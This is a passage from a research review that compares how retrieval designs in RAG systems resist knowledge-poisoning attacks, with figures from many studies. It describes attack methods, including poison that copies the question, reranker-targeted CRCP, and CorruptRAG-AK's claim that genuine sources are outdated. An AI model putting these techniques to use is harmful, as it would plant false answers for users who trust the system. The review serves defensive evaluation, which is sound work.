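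The joint attack's documents contained all of the question's keywords, so they partly resembled poison that copies the question. But Thornton never tested a document that simply copies the question and adds a false claim. Such a document would probably score well with both BM25 and dense retrieval.

### When the poison appears for every question

Hybrid retrieval made no difference on Wikipedia articles. Thornton planted 25 pairs of documents in a sample of 2,000 articles, and both documents reached the top five in every attack, with dense retrieval and all three hybrids. The paper still reports a success rate of 0% because none of the attacks was stealthy.

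Thornton wanted the planted documents to appear only when someone asked the target question, because a document that keeps turning up in unrelated answers is more likely to attract attention. An attack therefore counted as a failure if its documents appeared for 30% or more of a set of harmless questions. On the Wikipedia sample, the planted documents appeared for 92–100% of these questions on average.

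The reason seems to be that an encyclopedia has little text about login systems, so a planted page on the subject is the best match for almost any question that touches on security. An archive of security questions has many genuine pages that use the same vocabulary, and these can outrank the planted page on harmless questions. A pilot with nine attacks on each collection and k = 10 found a similar contrast, so the small sample can't be the whole explanation. In the pilot, both documents were retrieved in all nine attacks on Wikipedia and in four of the nine on the security archive.

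It makes sense to call the Wikipedia attacks failures if the attacker needs to stay hidden for months. An attacker who only wants to spread a false claim might prefer a document that appears in every answer, since users would see it until the operator noticed. Measured the way other studies measure exposure, the Wikipedia result is 100%, and adding BM25 did not lower it.

A smaller test on 156,777 documents from a network security company suggests that poisoned documents have to be tailored to the collection and its embedding model. Attacks written for other collections failed in all three scenarios, but attacks optimised with the company's own embedding model put planted documents in first or second place in every scenario. The failed attacks had used a different embedding model, so the company's unusual vocabulary may not explain their failure.

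### A much smaller effect in a larger test

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested hybrid retrieval on 3,452 NQ questions, with one poisoned document per question in a collection of 361,000 passages. The attack optimises documents against the dense retriever Contriever but keeps them fluent. A language model then adds a sentence with the false claim.

| Measure | Dense only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
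| Exposure, k = 5 | 76.8% | 68.1% |
| Exposure, k = 10 | 84.6% | 79.2% |
| Attack success | 57.5% | 52.3% |

Adding BM25 lowered exposure by 5–9 percentage points in Qian, whereas exposure fell to zero in Thornton. This is most likely because Qian builds each poisoned document from the genuine passage that the dense retriever ranks first for the question. That passage will often contain many of the question's words, and they can survive the optimisation even though it doesn't select for BM25 matches. Qian's attack also needs only one document in the results, while Thornton's needs two.

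The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but Qian's is the better guide for an operator facing an attacker who targets one question at a time, because it comes from far more questions and counts any retrieved poison as exposure. Hybrid retrieval should work best against passages aimed at many questions at once, since BM25 alone retrieved almost none of them, but none of these experiments tested hybrid retrieval against such passages.

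### Copied questions and flooded collections

When poisoned documents copy the question, combining scores can increase exposure. Sung and colleagues found planted documents in a hybrid's top ten for 100% of SciFact questions and 91% of NFCorpus questions. On NFCorpus, the figure was 88% for BM25 alone and 82% for latent semantic analysis alone. RRF makes this possible because it gives high scores to passages that rank fairly well on both lists. A passage ranked 12th on both lists scores 0.028, while one ranked fifth on one list and 80th on the other scores 0.023. A poisoned passage that narrowly misses the top ten on each list can therefore reach the combined top ten.

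*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tests BlendedRAG, which combines keyword and vector search, against the *PoisonedRAG* attack. With apparently 30 poisoned passages planted per question, the system gave the attacker's answer to 89% of NQ questions, 94% of HotpotQA questions and 87% of MS MARCO questions. A hybrid design can therefore fail on most questions when an attacker plants many passages for each one. The experiment has no matching run with dense retrieval alone, so it can't show whether the keyword search helped.

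### The retriever comparison in SafeRAG

*SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared BM25, a dense retriever, a hybrid of the two, and that hybrid with a reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved passages. They wrote 100 questions from Chinese news articles and tested four kinds of planted text. Which retriever was most resistant depended on the attack.

| Planted text | Result |
|---|---|
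| Repeats part of a true answer to crowd out the rest | Hybrid with reranker most resistant, then hybrid, BM25 and dense |
| Changes facts in a genuine passage | Hybrid with reranker more vulnerable |
| Hides an advertisement in a genuine passage | Little difference |
| Copies the question into a fake safety warning so that the model refuses to answer | Dense more vulnerable |

The hybrid helped most against text that contains no false claim. Ten versions of the same partial answer can fill the results and leave out everything else a reader needs, and a hybrid seems better at finding varied passages. The hybrid with a reranker did worse on the altered passages, which are closer to the poison in most other studies. Annotators changed as little as possible in those passages, so their BM25 and dense scores would probably stay close to those of the originals.

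The benchmark's retrieval accuracy score also makes exposure hard to isolate, because it averages the share of genuine passages found and the share of planted passages kept out. A retriever that finds 60% of the genuine passages and 50% of the planted ones scores 0.55. One that finds 80% of the genuine passages and 60% of the planted ones scores 0.60, even though it returns more poison. *SafeRAG* shows the sizes of the differences between retrievers only in charts, and with 100 questions, small differences could be due to chance.

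### The effect on ordinary searches

A defence may not be worth using if it makes search worse, and Thornton did not measure how the recommended weighting affected ordinary questions. Hybrid retrieval often improves results, but not always. In tests by Sung and colleagues on the clean SciFact collection, BM25 alone had an nDCG of 0.662, while their hybrid had 0.465 because latent semantic analysis, the dense retriever they combined with BM25, was weak. A stronger dense retriever should do better, but an operator would need to check this on the system's own questions before adding BM25 for security.

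## How the collection, reranking and the language model alter the result

The retriever is one of several factors that determine whether a poisoned passage changes an answer. The collection supplies the genuine passages that compete with it, a reranker may reorder the results, and the language model may or may not use the false claim in its answer. In the 432 configurations that Pereira and colleagues tested, changing the language model affected attack success more than changing the retriever did.

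### Exposure and adoption

Attack success is roughly exposure multiplied by the adoption rate, which is the share of exposed questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer.

Suppose the harbour museum is choosing between two versions of its assistant. The first has an exposure of 0.9 and an adoption rate of 0.5, so attacks succeed on 45% of the targeted questions. The second has an exposure of 0.7 and an adoption rate of 0.8, so attacks succeed on 56%. The second version gives more false answers even though its retriever is less exposed.

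*Architecture Matters* compares plain RAG with a recursive design, in which the language model writes code to search about 2,600 passages and calls itself on parts of them. For each question, the attacker planted one false passage that was not optimized to rank high.

| Design | Exposure | Adoption | Exposure × adoption | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
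| Recursive | 94.5% | 18.9% | 17.9% | 18.7% |

The recursive design was far more exposed because it read so much more text, yet attacks on it succeeded a little over half as often. The products are slightly too low because a system sometimes gives the attacker's answer without having seen the poison. With E for exposure and A for adoption, the exact formula is

$$\text{attack success}=E\,A+(1-E)\,B$$

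where B is how often the system gives that answer on unexposed questions. For plain RAG, B works out at about 2%.

Adoption depends on both the language model and what else is in the prompt. A retriever can therefore lower adoption as well as exposure, by finding better genuine passages or returning fewer poisoned ones.

Returning fewer poisoned passages may not help much if one remains. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined 92 cases in which *PoisonedRAG* passages had produced the attacker's answer on NQ, and repeated each one with a single planted passage at a time. In 91 cases, at least one passage was enough by itself. The test gave each attack several chances, so this doesn't mean that any single passage would be enough. Attacks that needed the model to combine a planted passage with a genuine one were much weaker. Among 311 HotpotQA questions, there were two clear successes in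 one set-up and none in another.

### More genuine answers in the collection

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested how adding correct answers to a collection affects attacks. They made a medium and a large expansion of each question set by adding texts that correctly answer its questions, then ran the same attacks with k = 5. The table shows attack success for poison that copies the question and for CorruptRAG-AK, which also claims that sources with the correct answer are out of date.

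| Question set | Copied question, original | Medium | Large | CorruptRAG-AK, original | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |

Part of the drop came from lower exposure. Before any attack, most NQ questions had only one correct text in the top five, so poisoned texts had few correct ones to displace. As the researchers added correct texts, poisoned texts that copied the question fell from 96% of the retrieved texts to 48% and then to 19%.

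Adoption of the poisoned answers probably fell too. In the large NQ collection, poison still took about one place in five on average, but the attack succeeded on only 3% of questions. In the *PoisonedRAG* preprint, one poisoned passage among five succeeded 48% of the time. The gap is large, although the two tests used different language models and the average may hide questions with no poison. Four passages that confirm the right answer should protect a system better than four that are merely on the same subject.

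CorruptRAG-AK held up better because of its content rather than its ranking. On the medium NQ collection, its retrieval score was slightly lower than that of the question-copying poison (0.40 against 0.48), but it succeeded more than four times as often.

The added texts also changed the effect of retrieving more passages (a larger k). On the original NQ collection, a larger k brought in mostly irrelevant text, and most attacks stayed effective. On the expanded collections, it brought in more poisoned text but also more correct answers, so most attacks did not become more effective. CorruptRAG was again an exception, as it became more effective on the medium NQ collection as k grew.

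The researchers tested this defence knowing which questions the attacker would target, and added answers to those questions. A museum could state the lighthouse's date on several pages, but it can't do so for every fact in its archive. Obscure facts that appear on only one page are likely to remain the easiest to attack.

### Chunking and reranking

Many systems run a reranker after the first search. Unlike a dense retriever, the usual kind of reranker processes the question and a passage together. This is too slow for a whole collection, but it predicts more accurately whether a passage answers the question.

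Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested four attacks on dense retrieval, with and without chunking and reranking. They tested *PoisonedRAG*; an attack from *The RAG Paradox*; Joint-GCG, which optimises its text for both the retriever and the language model; and their own attack, CRCP, which they designed to survive chunking and reranking. The table gives the range of attack success across six language models and three question sets.

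| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| *The RAG Paradox* | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Nie and colleagues attribute the failures to the older attacks making a whole document look relevant, when the software splits documents into chunks before searching. Suppose a poisoned page contains the question "When did the Marrow lighthouse enter service?" followed by "It opened in 1884." If the software splits the page between these sentences, one chunk has the question without its answer and the other has an answer that doesn't name the lighthouse, so a reranker is unlikely to favour either.

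They measured the damage with a signal retention rate, which divides the similarity of the best chunk by that of the whole document:

$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c}\,s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

Here s(q,c) is the similarity between the question q and a chunk c of the poisoned document D. Its median was 0.32 for *PoisonedRAG* with 128-character chunks and 0.81 for CRCP. The researchers estimate that a chunk needs about 0.70 to survive reranking reliably. CRCP does better because each part of its text concerns the question and gives the false answer without relying on the other parts.

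The size of the drop for *PoisonedRAG* is hard to explain. A copied question is usually short enough to fit in one 128-character chunk, and that chunk should match the user's question at least as well as the whole passage. The false claims that Zou and colleagues planted often succeeded even without a copied question, so losing the question shouldn't be enough to reduce success to 15%. Rerankers are also supposed to favour passages that give an answer, as these claims do.

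The chunks were also unusually small. Even 512 characters is only about a quarter of the length of Pereira and colleagues' smaller chunks, which were 512 tokens long. Most short poisoned passages would fit whole into a chunk of that size. The main comparison also added chunking and reranking together, so it can't show how much a reranker would protect a system with longer chunks.

A separate test of CRCP suggests that the reranker does matter. With GPT-4o, the full attack succeeded on 92% of NQ questions. Its success rate fell to 56% without the part that targets the reranker, and an attack optimised only for retrieval succeeded on 14%. An attacker without access to the system's reranker can use a publicly available model of a similar design instead.

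The study didn't include BM25. With BM25, short chunks might even make question-copying poison stronger, because BM25 favours short passages and a chunk that contains the whole question keeps all its matching words.

### What the system does with the retrieved passages

Some systems do more than put the top passages into one prompt. *Architecture Matters* tested four designs with the same language model, GPT-5-mini, and the same dense retriever, Contriever:

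- Plain RAG gives the model the top ten passages once.
- Agentic RAG lets the model search again with different words and open particular documents.
- The debate design, MADAM-RAG, gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue, and another copy writes the final answer.
- The recursive design searches every passage from the Wikipedia articles that appear in the top 100 results.

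The attacker planted one passage for each of 921 NQ questions. Attack success in the table counts only questions that the design answered correctly without poison.

| Design | Clean accuracy | Attack success, ordinary false passage | Attack success, CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

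Under CorruptRAG-AK, attack success differed by nearly 58 percentage points across the four designs, even though the poisoned passage reached the model for almost every question in each. In the 432 configurations, graph retrieval lowered attack success by 14 points compared with BM25. The two experiments used different attacks and models, but the larger gap between designs suggests an operator may gain more by changing how the system uses retrieved passages than by changing the retriever.

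The recursive design's low rate may be due as much to the amount of text it had as to its reasoning. Its one poisoned passage was among about 2,600 others, compared with nine others in plain RAG. Plain RAG wasn't tested with the same amount of text, so the results can't separate the two explanations. The experiment also included only questions for which the top ten contained a correct passage, so every design had one to compare with the poisoned passage. An archive with only one page on a subject would provide less to compare.

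Ordinary false passages succeeded least often against agentic RAG, probably because its repeated searches find other sources that contradict them. Agentic RAG was more vulnerable to CorruptRAG-AK, which gives the model a reason to dismiss other sources by claiming they are outdated. When agentic RAG gave a wrong answer under this attack, it repeated some of the attack's characteristic wording 63% of the time, compared with 34% for plain RAG.

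The debate design was less useful than its low attack success suggests, because it gave no definite answer to 41% of questions even when no documents were poisoned. The answer check in He's building-rules thesis had the same problem. The version tested differed from the original MADAM-RAG, so the original might do better.

The paper also estimated why CorruptRAG-AK works better than an ordinary false passage. For plain RAG, 18 points of the 50-point gap came from reaching the prompt more often and 32 from more persuasive text. For agentic RAG, the more persuasive text accounted for 30 of 35 points. A retriever unaffected by copied questions would therefore remove only the smaller part of this attack's advantage.

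The safer designs are slower. The median answer took 6.4 seconds with plain RAG, 11 seconds with agentic RAG and 79.5 seconds with the recursive design. Someone checking a building regulation may accept a wait of over a minute, but a visitor standing in front of a lighthouse probably won't.

A system can also avoid poisoned documents by not searching. In the 2025 benchmark, FLARE, which retrieves documents only when the model seems to need them, resisted attacks well. But this works only for facts the model learned in training, and people often use RAG to supply facts that are missing from it.

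Defences that inspect the retrieved passages give mixed results, and their performance against known attacks seems to be a poor guide to how they will handle new ones. TrustRAG, which looks for suspicious clusters of passages and then tries to resolve conflicts among the rest, cut CorruptRAG-AK's success rate on NQ from 88% to 4% in the same benchmark. But Nie and colleagues found that CRCP still succeeded on 68–79% of questions with TrustRAG in place.

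### False relations that the model ignores

The gap between retrieval and adoption also appears in graphs that people edit directly, such as Wikidata. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added false relations to parts of Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. In their example, a system is asked which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. Adding one link between Manchester and England can lead it to answer the United Kingdom.

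The attacker could see the graph but not the retriever, the language model or the correct answers. For each question, the attacker used a language model to suggest five plausible wrong answers, then added up to four relations leading to each. This added at most 20 relations to about 4,200 genuine ones. The added relations used only entities and relation types already in the graph, which made them harder to notice.

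The systems retrieved at least one false relation for over 90% of the attacked questions. But on Complex WebQuestions, whose questions often need several steps, SubgraphRAG repeated a retrieved false answer only about half the time, so the attack succeeded around 45% of the time, close to the result for the museum's first version above. When a system adopted false answers, they usually made up most of its reply.

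The effect of the false relations varied widely between systems. On WebQSP, a set of simpler questions, a false answer came first in 43% of RoG's replies but only 14% of GCR's. RoG writes its answers with a single model trained on the graph. GCR uses such a model only to propose candidates, and a general-purpose model then chooses among them. The general-purpose model may have learned enough in training to reject the false candidates, but this advantage would probably shrink for private or recent facts.

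Zhao and colleagues also changed the model that writes RoG's answers while keeping the retrieved relations the same. They measured F1, which combines the share of RoG's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that RoG finds.

| Model writing the answer | F1, clean | F1, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| RoG's own model | 70.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.7% | 33.0% |
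| GPT-3.5 | 56.5% | 36.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 22.8% |

They conclude that models better at reasoning over the graph are more sensitive to poison. RoG's own model lost the most, but it started highest and still finished slightly ahead. Every model in the table lost between 36% and 46% of its clean score, so on this measure the choice of model affected overall accuracy more than resistance to poison. All of these models are now old.

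### Accuracy and cost as the collection grows

To be useful, a retriever that resists poison must still find the right document. *BM25 Wins at Scale* measured how well several systems answered 500 questions about a fictional company as its archive grew from 1,144 documents to 511,959. The useful documents stayed the same, so each larger archive only added more text to search through. The table shows a combined score for correctness and completeness, with k = 5 where the system has such a setting. A dash means the researchers did not build or test the system at that size.

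| Documents | BM25 | Dense | HippoRAG 2 | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7% | 58.1% | 66.2% | 45.9% | 48.0% |
| 2,254 | 71.4% | 55.7% | 63.1% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| 6,980 | 70.1% | 51.0% | 58.6% | 38.4% | – |
| 131,876 | 55.2% | 36.0% | 41.0% | – | – |
| 511,959 | 50.5% | 29.9% | – | – | – |

BM25 scored highest of these systems at every size and kept about two thirds of its original score in the full archive, while dense retrieval kept about half. The precise names and terms in the questions suited BM25, and the dense retriever used a small embedding model. However, Sung and colleagues found that dense retrieval outperformed BM25 on their clean collections.

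The archive also contained what the paper calls adversarial documents, but no attacker wrote them. The researchers selected 326 documents from the archive that were about the right subject but gave the wrong version, date or decision, plus 99 lures for questions that the archive couldn't answer. They took all of these candidates from BM25's search results, which should have made the test harder for BM25 than for the other systems.

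These documents are more like an outdated page in the museum's archive than a planted page. They show which systems confuse similar facts, and in the paper, graph retrieval tends to favour related but wrong material. A planted document that copies the expected question might behave differently. As an archive grows, its rank might fall less than the genuine document's, because few new pages would match the question so closely.

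The systems differ even more in the computation they need than in accuracy. BM25 needs no language model to build its index, and dense retrieval needs only embeddings. The graph systems that rely on a language model must run it on every chunk. For the full archive, the researchers estimate that a single installation would take about three days to build HippoRAG 2's graph, 50 days for GraphRAG's and four years for LightRAG's. LightRAG is so slow because it keeps rewriting its descriptions as it merges new mentions of the same entity.

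An operator can delete a poisoned page from a BM25 or dense index fairly easily, but removing a false claim from LightRAG's merged descriptions could require rebuilding part of the graph.

Whether extra resistance is worth a loss of accuracy depends partly on how common attacks are and how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a graph system gives 8 fewer correct answers than BM25 per 100 ordinary questions, but 14 fewer attacks per 100 succeed against it. The first gap is close to that of HippoRAG 2 in the smallest archive, and the second to that of the document-link graph in the 432 configurations, though no experiment has measured both on one system. If attackers target 100 of the museum's next 10,000 questions, the graph would prevent 14 false answers but lose 792 correct ones among the other 9,900. A hospital might still accept that trade-off if the 14 answers concerned drug doses.

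Letting a model search repeatedly may avoid some of this trade-off. On 150 questions in the full archive, an agent that used BM25 scored 69.4%, compared with 54.8% for BM25 alone, but it used about 17 times as many tokens per question. Agents that searched the company's files without an index scored only 36.9%, and they sometimes gave unsupported answers when the archive contained no answer. The researchers didn't test the BM25 agent against poisoned documents, and the agent in *Architecture Matters* used dense retrieval, so it is unknown whether one system could have both the higher accuracy and the lower attack success.
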